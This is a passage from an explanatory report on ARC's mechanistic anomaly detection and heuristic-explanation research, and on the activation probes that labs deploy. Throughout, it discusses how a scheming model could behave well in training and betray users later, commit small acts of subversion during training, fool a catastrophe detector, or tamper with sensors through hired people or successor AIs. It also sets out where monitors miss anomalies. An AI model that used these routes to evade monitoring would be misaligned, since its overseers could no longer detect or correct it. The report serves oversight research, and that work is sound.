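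The third is more damaging. Instead of tampering directly, the AI could hire people to do it, or build another AI for the purpose. If part of the hiring plan were deleted, probably nobody would turn up, and the cameras would all show an empty vault. Instead of actions, one could try deleting parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the hired people will get to the second camera. But an honest defence also relies on facts like the constancy of gravity, and nobody knows whether the predicted picture would stay consistent if the builder deleted those. Filan's problem also applies here, because "the hired people did what they were told" explains what every camera shows. In a 2026 reply, Christiano agreed that an AI that builds another AI can't be sure the new one is aligned, and said that ARC's methods come with no guarantee about such successors.

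Finally, the robber may also tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI guards the diamond and protects every camera from the robber. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber gets to some of the cameras but not others, and their footage becomes inconsistent. The test would flag an AI that did everything right. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

### Whether a deceptive model changes its reasons

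The ε rule was also supposed to catch a model that behaves well in training only because it has to. In Christiano's view, such a model's answers vary with its beliefs during training, but with its strategy once it turns on its users. Christiano expects the same of a model that makes honest predictions but suspects it is in a simulation built to influence models like it. At a key moment, it might predict whatever it thinks the simulators would show it, which should also register as an anomaly.

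Matolcsi is unsure that the reason changes at all. A scheming model always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, which means behaving well in training and betraying us later. A broad definition of the usual reason would therefore cover the betrayal, while a narrow one would cause false alarms whenever something new happened.

The rule doesn't require us to settle on one description. Suppose the explanation contains one mechanism that makes the model's answers follow its beliefs when it sees nothing to gain by lying, and another that makes them follow its strategy when it sees an opportunity. The first accounts for all of the trusted data, so a sub-explanation can leave out the second and will then fail to account for the lie. A broader sub-explanation would cover both, but this doesn't change the score, which is the minimum over sub-explanations. That favours Christiano's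 view, as long as the explanation splits into these two parts. If it listed the pursuit of power as a single mechanism, there would be nothing to leave out. The rule also doesn't prevent the false alarms, since it will flag harmless behaviour that depends on a condition that never arose in training.

An explanation might also obscure the problem if it includes the model's good behaviour as an assumption. Christiano (2026) argues in reply that "the model behaves nicely" is far too complicated to be a basic fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. An explanation made of simpler facts would have to derive the good behaviour from the model's mechanisms for planning, memory and inference. If the model were checking for opportunities to lie, the check would show up in those mechanisms.

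Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion during training. If its strategy determined 2% of the trusted outputs and ε were 0.01, no plausibly good sub-explanation could leave the strategy out, and the later betrayal would count as normal. Raising ε to 0.03 would fix this but would also flag every harmless mechanism that determines up to 3% of the trusted outputs.

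### Safe distillation

ARC often works on an easier problem, safe distillation, in which nobody has to decide what counts as unusual. Developers have a slow model that they trust and a fast model, trained on the same tasks, that they don't. The slow model's answer is right by definition. The detector has to flag cases where the fast model's answer differs, without running the slow model and using only about as much computation as the fast one.

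Christiano and colleagues expressed this in terms of their heuristic estimator G in 2024. Let *f* be the fast model and *s* the slow one. The builder looks for arguments π that make

G(E[‖*f*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)‖²] | π)

low, so that π explains why the two models usually agree. For a new input *x*\*, the builder then computes

G(*s*(*x*\*) | π, the record of *f*'s computation on *x*\*).

This estimate of the slow model's answer will be close to the fast model's answer if the reason for their agreement still holds, but may differ from it otherwise. When they differ, the estimate could even replace the fast model's answer. A novel defence of the diamond is no longer a problem in principle, because it counts as normal whenever the slow model would have chosen it too. Making the estimate also seems possible in principle, since the fast model solves the same problems and its activations should contain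 most of what is needed to predict the right answer.

Matolcsi gives a counterexample from chess. The slow model is minimax, an algorithm that finds the best move by working through every possible continuation, and the fast model is a neural network that plays very well. The two often choose the same move, but the network has no parts that correspond to the steps of an exhaustive search. It is therefore hard to imagine an argument that explains the agreement and also reveals when the network plays badly on purpose.

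A builder could instead look inside the network for its rating of each move and check whether it plays the move it rates highest. That might work, but it doesn't use minimax. This supports Matolcsi's broader complaint that a trusted slow model clarifies the question but doesn't help answer it, so the builder still has to detect anomalies from examples.

The same difficulty arises with more realistic pairs of models, such as a fast model that answers in a single pass and a slow one that reasons at length, searches the web and consults people. An explanation of why they agree would have to include facts about what is on the web. In the 2026 reply, Christiano proposes learning such facts from data and explaining only what happens inside the computation. For example, Christiano expects that one could work out from a chess model's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of beating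 a given opponent. This would help explain how the network plays but would not link its play to minimax.

### Harmless novelty in the other detectors

Activation and attribution detectors have the same problem, as EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population task show. In layer 16, the direction of greatest variance separates Alice's questions from Bob's. The second direction separates the trusted questions from Alice's harder ones, possibly because it tracks the size of the city. Anyone who knows the labels can see that only the first difference matters, but a Mahalanobis detector adds up the displacement along both.

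SciQ has a more extreme shift. The right answer is "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so nearly every honest answer in the test differs from the usual answer in the trusted set. EleutherAI thinks this probably makes SciQ very hard for any anomaly detector.

AUROC can hide the false alarms that such shifts cause. The detector using activations scored 1.00 on Mistral's population task, which means it ranked the inputs perfectly. But if Alice's hard questions also lie well outside the trusted region, a threshold set on trusted data could flag most of them too.

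With two sensors, the builder might use attribution to trace each predicted reading separately back to the model's parts and check whether both depend on a shared part. In the two-route example, both readings depend on *z* when a new defence protects the diamond, but one depends on *e*₁ and the other on *e*₂ when someone forges them. This works only if the detector records the shared part. A distance computed from activations can't be used this way, because it doesn't connect outputs to their causes.

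The influence method of Keenan and colleagues treats a new way of defending the diamond as suspicious if it doesn't share a reason with any trusted example. Weights shared between mechanisms could prevent this. If the model uses the same weights to recognise a safe diamond however it was protected, the new case will still correlate with the trusted ones. But shared weights also make forgeries harder to catch.

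Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, though it is unclear how reliable they would be in realistic settings. A weak detector can still help people choose which cases to inspect. Its usefulness depends on how often the model encounters harmless cases that the trusted set didn't cover, which tests on a fixed set of quirky questions can't measure.

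## How far explanations can be computed from weights

Every rule for separating good reasons from bad ones first requires an explanation of the model's behavior. Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on finding such explanations. Its measurable target is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does.

### Why average outputs matter

ARC connects this target to rare catastrophes. Suppose developers have a second system, *C*, that examines a model's output and returns 1 if the output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They want to train the model until the average of *C* is close to zero. If they measure that average by sampling, they may never draw a catastrophic output.

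Suppose that *C* returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, which needs about three million runs in total.

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to sample. A model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has publicly factored. ARC would like to train that behaviour out of the model even though nobody can produce the trigger.

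### The matching sampling principle

If we average a network's output over *N* random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC writes *N* as 1/ε², so 10,000 samples correspond to ε = 0.01. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator with a good enough explanation can always do as well as sampling in about the same time.

Let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *x* is a random input and *c* is a randomly chosen question about the network. The principle holds that every architecture *M* has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

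- G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
- G is mechanistic.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Mike Winer, in a June 2026 account of ARC's research, describes it as never assuming that behaviour we haven't seen resembles behaviour we have. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, our default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs we try. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts an output of 1 for each of those hundred inputs and keeps the default of 0 for the rest.

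The same rule applies inside the network, so a correlation between two neurons on a hundred samples doesn't show that they are correlated in general. This rule excludes every detector in the earlier sections that learns what is normal from recorded activations. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

ARC gives an example of how such a restricted method could keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, although a simple heuristic argument gives 0.5. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only ten of the bits affect the output, π can list them, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact average. π describes this structure but doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the combinations, because that is just chance. The estimator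 uses its running time to compute that part.

If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it treats the rest as equally likely to give 0 or 1, and its error is only somewhat lower than that of sampling. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in general, although it expects to do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

An explanation is of little use if it can't be found. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a training algorithm *T* turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm *E* turns the same seed into the explanation π, taking at most a constant factor longer than *T*. *E* follows the training and adds to the explanation as *T* adds structure to the weights. If *E* takes as long as *T*, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

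Explaining a network may also require following its training. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting its code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, nobody could explain it from the finished weights alone.

### Cumulant propagation through one ReLU layer

ARC's most successful algorithm of this kind is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate the cumulants of each layer in turn, without running the network on any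 input.

Take two independent Gaussian inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

*z*₁ = *x*₁,  *z*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂,

and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to get *h*₁ = max(*z*₁, 0) and *h*₂ = max(*z*₂, 0).

The weights are easy to handle because cumulants follow exact rules under addition and multiplication by constants. Both *z*₁ and *z*₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

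The ReLU is harder. The algorithm replaces it with a series of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion, chosen to fit well when the input is Gaussian. For mean 0 and variance 1, the series begins

max(*z*, 0) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5*z* + 0.199(*z*² − 1) + …

The constant term, 0.399, is the mean of *h*₁ and of *h*₂. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ have covariance ρ, the series also gives

Cov(*h*₁, *h*₂) = 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

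With ρ = 0.6, the first term gives 0.150 and the first two give 0.179. The exact covariance is 0.180.

Suppose the next layer computes max(*h*₁ − *h*₂, 0). The estimate of its average depends on which cumulants the algorithm has kept:

| Cumulants kept | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 |
| Also the covariance of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 0.227 |
| Also those of third and fourth order | 0.206 |
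| True average | 0.178 |

The last estimate is still 16% too high because *h*₁ − *h*₂, which is exactly zero on 35% of inputs, is far from Gaussian. A neuron that sums hundreds of weakly related values usually has a distribution much closer to Gaussian, so the algorithm should work better on wide networks.

### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirm this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as a ReLU to every neuron. Their algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates the network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

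In a random network of width *n*, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n*. At width 256 that is about 0.06, so the second term in the covariance series above is 2% of the first, and cutting the series short causes little error. But the variance of a single neuron corresponds to ρ = 1, where the first two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341 at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. If the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one summary number from the next order up.

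With these two adjustments, an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order *K* has a mean squared error proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the network's width. Removing them stopped the error from falling as the networks got wider.

Higher-order cumulants take a lot of computation, since a network of width 256 has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants per layer. Wu and colleagues found a factorised form that reduces the number of values by a factor of about the width, *n*. For a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² and the factorised algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so the theoretical speed-up is proportional to *n*. The proof covers average performance over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε² is at most about 1/*n*². It guarantees that the factorised algorithm is faster than sampling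 at some width, but doesn't establish how large that width is.

The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. The factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 with four. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that some four-layer estimates needed less than 1/100 of the operations that sampling needed to reach the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

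ARC's algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, despite needing fewer operations. Most of that time goes on steps that involve few operations, and Wu and colleagues leave out of their count some redundant arithmetic that the current code still performs. ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code, so the gap may well shrink.

Depth is a more fundamental problem. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for *L* hidden layers, the error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. With *K* = 3, doubling the number of layers would raise this bound eightfold. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

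ARC has also had some success on random problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes an algorithm that estimates how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. It multiplies in one clause at a time, simplifying the running product after each step so that it doesn't grow exponentially. The algorithm roughly matches sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The same approach falls further short of sampling on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

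### Rare events

Low probability estimation is ARC's name for the problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied it on small transformer language models, where the rare event was the model picking a particular unlikely token. They fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to the tail. This beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, worked better still.

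On random networks, Wu and colleagues got good estimates of the probability of rare events without finding any examples of them. They used cumulant propagation to estimate how often a neuron in the fourth layer would exceed a threshold of 3, using about as many operations as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling on that budget is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation's error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about two in a million, and the method remained better than the others until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

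These rare events are in the far tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution and occur when many small contributions happen to add up. A backdoor, or a date check that changes the model's behaviour, depends on specific structure that random weights almost never contain. The result shows that one can estimate the chance of an unsampled event from the weights, but it doesn't show that the method would find a hidden trigger.

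Developers could also train a model directly against such an estimate. In ordinary training, a dangerous event that never appears in the samples has no effect on the weights, but it could still affect a mechanistic estimate. As a first trial, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising the estimated difference between them. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

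### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms, acknowledging that they "break down as the depth grows". The contest runs on the competition platform AIcrowd. Each entry receives the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activation of every neuron within a fixed budget of operations. Its rank depends on its error in the final layer. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

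The first main phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, didn't support this. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that nearly all of the 864 that scored better than their own were undocumented.

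Another entrant measured how the comparison depends on the network's shape. Each value in the table, from *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, is the median error of the entrant's analytic method divided by that of plain sampling with matched computation. A value below 1 means the analytic method had the lower median error.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
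|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the size used in the first phase, the two methods were about equal, so a modest improvement to sampling was enough to win.

For the second phase, which closed in October, AIcrowd switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, an entrant ranked around tenth in September, reports beating sampling by a factor of about 200 at this size. Like Wu and colleagues, 504aldo tracks third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues' version would have needed 3.7 times the permitted operations, but 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the limit. Tracking third-order cumulants made the error about 180 times lower than tracking only means and covariances.

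These are public leaderboard figures from before the deadline, and the final ranking depends on a fresh set of networks. They support the theory that greater width gives cumulant methods an advantage. They give less evidence about depth, because the organisers had halved it.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of 504aldo's code. ARC had encouraged this, partly to find out how much language models can contribute now that progress on some of its core problems can be scored.

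### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which ARC doesn't have yet, would be a way to update the estimator each time training changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation can drop high-order cumulants in a wide random network because they are small, but training can make some of them large. In the earlier example of three activations whose product is always +1, the covariances are all zero but the joint third-order cumulant is 1, so an algorithm that tracks third-order cumulants would detect the pattern. If training tied ten activations together in the same way, the pattern would show up only at the tenth order. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten neurons from a layer of 256, which is far too many to check.

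The estimator would therefore need an explanation π that specifies which high-order cumulants to track, and π would have to change slightly with each training step. The estimator doesn't need π for random networks.

ARC has also considered advice that describes a more structured random process, from which the trained weights could have been a typical draw. An estimator that works on typical draws might then work on the trained network too. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by applying a function to its weights that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the useful structure might be in the function's output instead of in the weights.

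The simplest trained network that ARC has worked on has one very wide hidden layer. Its first layer of weights is random, and training adjusts only the second. Even here, ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work, since some choices of the second-layer weights would make high-order cumulants the largest.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. It collects the coefficients of each degree into a table, and an exact formula then gives the output's cumulants as an infinite sum of products of these tables. The explanation supplies the tables, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside the weights. Adding up the series remains unsolved. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but otherwise the estimator needs a method for identifying negligible terms.

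Winer's 2026 account suggests that computing explanations from weights remains the weakest part of the programme. ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and passing it to an estimator. Winer writes that good small examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Facts that no weights can prove

Matolcsi's greatest worry about finding explanations was that some of what a model has learned has no explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes an election, which nobody could deduce from the weights, so an explanation has to accept the connection between the two words as a brute fact. But then the model's good behaviour could count as a brute fact too, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide what an explanation may accept as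 a brute fact.

Even with a clear line, the search would need a rule for what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If deeper explanations score better, the search might try to rediscover Newton's theory and run out of time before it reached anything related to deception. One could limit the search to what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi doubts that this means anything for the tiny networks ARC was studying, such as those that find the second largest number in a list.

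An ARC researcher conceded in 2025 that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In a 2026 reply, Christiano agreed that this was worrying, because it left no good reason to reject "the model tells the truth" as another brute fact. But he said ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to use examples only to learn facts about the data.

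Winer defends this difference in treatment by arguing that training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. ARC can therefore accept samples as evidence about the data but not about the model. This seems reasonable for facts about physics, but less so for text that somebody wrote to manipulate the model.

Christiano also thinks the search no longer has to pick out which parts of the computation to explain. The explanation should record all the structure that training put into the network, whatever question somebody later asks. The estimator handles unstructured details by running for longer, as with the 1,024 combinations in the circuit. For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes one explanation with about a trillion parameters could answer typical questions. A question that takes *n* bits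 to specify might need another *n* bits of advice.

Researchers would still have to choose which facts to learn from the data. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, on the theory that this will include everything the model could have learned. If a model treats falling apples and the orbiting Moon as separate facts, the search would not have to discover gravity.

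This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, but Christiano accepts that it makes the programme look much more ambitious. He argues that moving the difficulty to the early steps makes the later ones more plausible. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer excuse an unexplained result in a purely computational setting as a brute fact. The network with 432 weights is a test in such a setting, and at the start of 2026 ARC could not yet match sampling on it.

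### Where anomaly detection stands

In 2025, ARC's plan still gave anomaly detection a specific role. A model more capable than the catastrophe detector *C* might learn to fool it, so ARC proposed adding an anomaly detector *A* that returns 1 when *C* reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to lower the average of the larger of the two outputs. If *A* flagged the deception as an unusual reason, the model could no longer score well by fooling *C*.

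In Winer's 2026 version of the plan, developers monitor training for new structure, turn it into advice, estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that chance. Anomaly detection is the only part Winer marks as optional. Winer thinks it would solve both deception and the exploitation of flawed rewards if it worked, but cannot say how it would work. Some colleagues at ARC are more optimistic, but the group has mostly set the subject aside for now.

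Without anomaly detection, developers need another way to define a good outcome that a capable model can't fake. This is the same problem as in the example of the diamond and the camera. Winer considers it the most neglected part of the programme, and describes it as the technical problem of telling an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good.

Better estimates of averages would not solve the problem by themselves. In the two-route example, cumulant propagation gives the exact average output, 0.9, without sampling. But it relies on the covariance of *u* and *v*, which does not reveal the forgery.

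## What each method would need on a frontier model

Johnston et al. and Keenan et al. tested their detectors on language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and ARC's explanations cover far smaller networks. To use any of these methods on a frontier model, a developer would have to pay for the computation, find trusted examples and tolerate false alarms, while relying on evidence from much smaller models.

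| Method | Extra computation | Trusted data | What causes false alarms | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Far below 1% of a forward pass, if scored at one token | More examples than the hidden state has entries | Any unfamiliar input | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attribution patching | About one backward pass | Enough to describe the usual effects of each part | Harmless inputs that use the parts in a new way | Llama 3.1 8B |
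| Influence on trusted examples | Hundreds of forward passes | 313 trusted and 4,096 sampling examples in the language tests | Requests unlike every trusted one | Llama 3.1 8B, with a simple trigger only |
| Heuristic explanation | Perhaps as much as training, once per model; unknown per input | A distribution on which bad reasons are rare | Mechanisms that the trusted data can spare | None |

### Computation

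A model with 125 layers and a hidden state of 16,384 entries, four times as many as in Llama 3.1 8B, would have about 400 billion parameters if it had the usual transformer proportions. A covariance matrix for one layer would have 16,384², or about 268 million, entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, it would take 1.1 gigabytes, and the matrices for all the layers would take 134 gigabytes.

Computing the Mahalanobis distance for one token at one layer takes about 540 million operations, while running the layer on that token takes about 6.4 billion. Scoring every token at every layer would add about 8% to the computation needed to run the model. Scoring only the last token of a 1,000-token prompt would add less than 0.01%.

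Attribution patching needs gradients for the activations but not for the weights, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The developer also has to keep every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them, which software for serving models normally doesn't do. EleutherAI's tests used questions with one-word answers. For a long reply, the developer would need to differentiate some other number, such as the log-probability of the whole reply, and could compute it only once the reply was complete.

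The influence method takes 26 seconds per example on Llama 3.1 8B. If that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 22 minutes of GPU time per input. But the method took 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters despite its name, so the time only about doubled while the number of parameters tripled. Extrapolating from these two measurements, which are a weak basis for a trend, gives about six minutes. At a billion requests a day, the method would need 15 million GPUs running continuously under the first estimate, or 4 million under the second.

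Both estimates assume that 1,000 sampling steps are still enough, that the developer scores hundreds of examples together, and that splitting the model across several GPUs adds no overhead. If 250 steps are enough for language models, as they were for an image classifier, both estimates fall by about three quarters. Storing the sampled weights to check requests as they arrive would take 800 terabytes for 1,000 copies of this model at 16 bits per weight.

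No algorithm exists yet for finding heuristic explanations of large networks, but ARC hopes to find them using at most a constant multiple of the compute used in training. The developer would need to do this once per model. If training took 30 million GPU-hours and finding the explanation took as many, the same compute would cover about 80 million influence checks at 22 minutes each, or about two hours of traffic at a billion requests a day. Applying the explanation to each input would take additional compute.

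### Monitors that laboratories already run

Laboratories already read activations on live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Anthropic ran on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It ran as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Its first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

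Google has deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says a similar probe runs on all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

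Anthropic trained its probe on synthetic conversations about subjects related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each labelled harmful or harmless. Google trained its probe on prompts labelled as attacks or benign. OpenAI describes its classifiers as focused on sensitive domains, which suggests that they were also trained on labelled examples. No laboratory appears to have announced a monitor trained on normal data alone.

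Supervised monitors of this kind detect dangerous content, while a mechanistic anomaly detector flags outputs produced for unusual reasons. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent because it is trying to be helpful, as it is with every other request, the output is dangerous but the reason is the usual one. If it inserts a flaw into an accounting program because it sees a chance to gain from it, the reason is unusual, but the conversation may look nothing like a weapons request. A developer could train a probe on labelled examples of such sabotage, but would first have to obtain them, and the probe might miss new kinds of sabotage.

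*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives some evidence that supervised probes can generalise. Probes trained on synthetic conversations detected high-stakes situations in several real datasets with an average AUROC above 0.91. But the developers knew in advance what the probes had to detect.

### Evidence from small models

Detectors that learn only from normal examples have been tested only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence is limited even at that size. Keenan and colleagues tried their harder backdoors only on Gemma 2B and list the effect of model size as an open question. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may be effective where the stakes are low, but high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

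A frontier model also works on much longer inputs than the quirky questions, and long inputs can make a probe fail even when it is trained on labelled data. In experiments at Google, Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones, presumably because harmless text diluted the signal. Replacing the average with the highest value of a moving average cut the misses in long prompts to 2%, but the probe then flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1% of ordinary short ones. The researchers eventually found designs that did well on both kinds of error without training on long prompts.

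Having labelled attacks at every length made it possible to compare designs. Someone building an anomaly detector must make the same choice about which tokens to record and how to combine them, but has no examples to show which choice fails.

Labelled attacks also allow adversarial testing. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. They could tell that an attack had worked when the model answered a forbidden question. To test an anomaly detector this way, a developer would need a frontier model with a deliberately planted second mechanism. The doubts about artificial anomalies in small models would apply to that model too.

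### A billion requests a day

At a billion requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces ten million false flags a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 100,000 people working full time. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which at the same volume would still be 500,000 flags a day.

Lowering the rate means missing more anomalies, and AUROC alone doesn't show how many. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The share of anomalies caught then depends on the false-alarm rate as follows:

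| AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, influence on the software engineer trigger | 72% | 35% |
| 0.87, average for activations on Mistral | 23% | 4% |
| 0.74, average for activations on Llama | 8% | 1% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, especially in the tails, where a deployed detector would operate. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Still, a detector with a respectable AUROC can miss almost all anomalies at a tolerable false alarm rate.

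Such a low rate is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a detector flags fewer than one in 2,000 normal inputs, the developer needs about 6,000 fresh trusted examples with no alarms. For a rate of one in a million, the developer needs three million. These examples must also resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. Keenan and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the running statistics of live scores, which would keep the number of flags manageable. But the threshold would also shift if the model's behaviour gradually worsened.

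A developer could respond to a mechanistic anomaly by passing the request to an older model that it trusts more, instead of sending it to a person. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5.6. It acknowledges that the model's stricter cyber safeguards create friction for harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Using an older model as a fallback makes false alarms much less of a problem on ordinary requests. It doesn't help with tasks that only the newest model can do, which are also the ones where people are least able to check the answer.

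### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Anthropic's supervised system already has the two-stage form that Keenan and colleagues propose for theirs, in which a cheap activation monitor selects the inputs that get a more expensive check. In the December trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores to make the final decision. This cost about one fortieth as much as running an earlier classifier on all traffic. Google found that using a probe, with Gemini 2.5 Flash added only when the probe was uncertain, produced fewer errors, weighted by seriousness, than using Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these error rates was large. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

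The savings would not be enough to run the influence method at this scale. If the first stage passed on 5.5% of a billion requests and each check took 22 minutes, the second stage would still need about 830,000 GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, it could check only about 0.07% of traffic.

The first stage also limits what the system can catch. Anthropic's probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier at recognising attacks, so it missed few of them. But the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.55 on the software engineer trigger. Under the same Gaussian assumption as before, a first stage that forwards 5.5% of normal prompts would forward about 8% of triggered ones. The influence method would never be applied to the other 92%, even if it could have recognised them. With TED, the best activation detector on that trigger, the first stage would forward about 28% of triggered prompts.

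A better first stage for this purpose might estimate how much harm a bad answer could do, rather than how normal the activations look. The high-stakes probes were built for roughly this job, as a first filter that sends conversations to monitors that use more compute. The influence check would cover every decision above some level of estimated harm, including those an activation detector would not flag. But nobody has tested this combination, and it would leave anomalies in low-stakes requests unexamined.

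The influence method's delay also limits where it can be used. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 pauses its output while a second check decides whether to block it. Users may accept a pause of a second or two, but not several minutes. Unless a developer ran the sampled weights in parallel on many machines, the method would be better suited to auditing finished conversations or approving actions that can wait.

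### Who can vouch for the reasons

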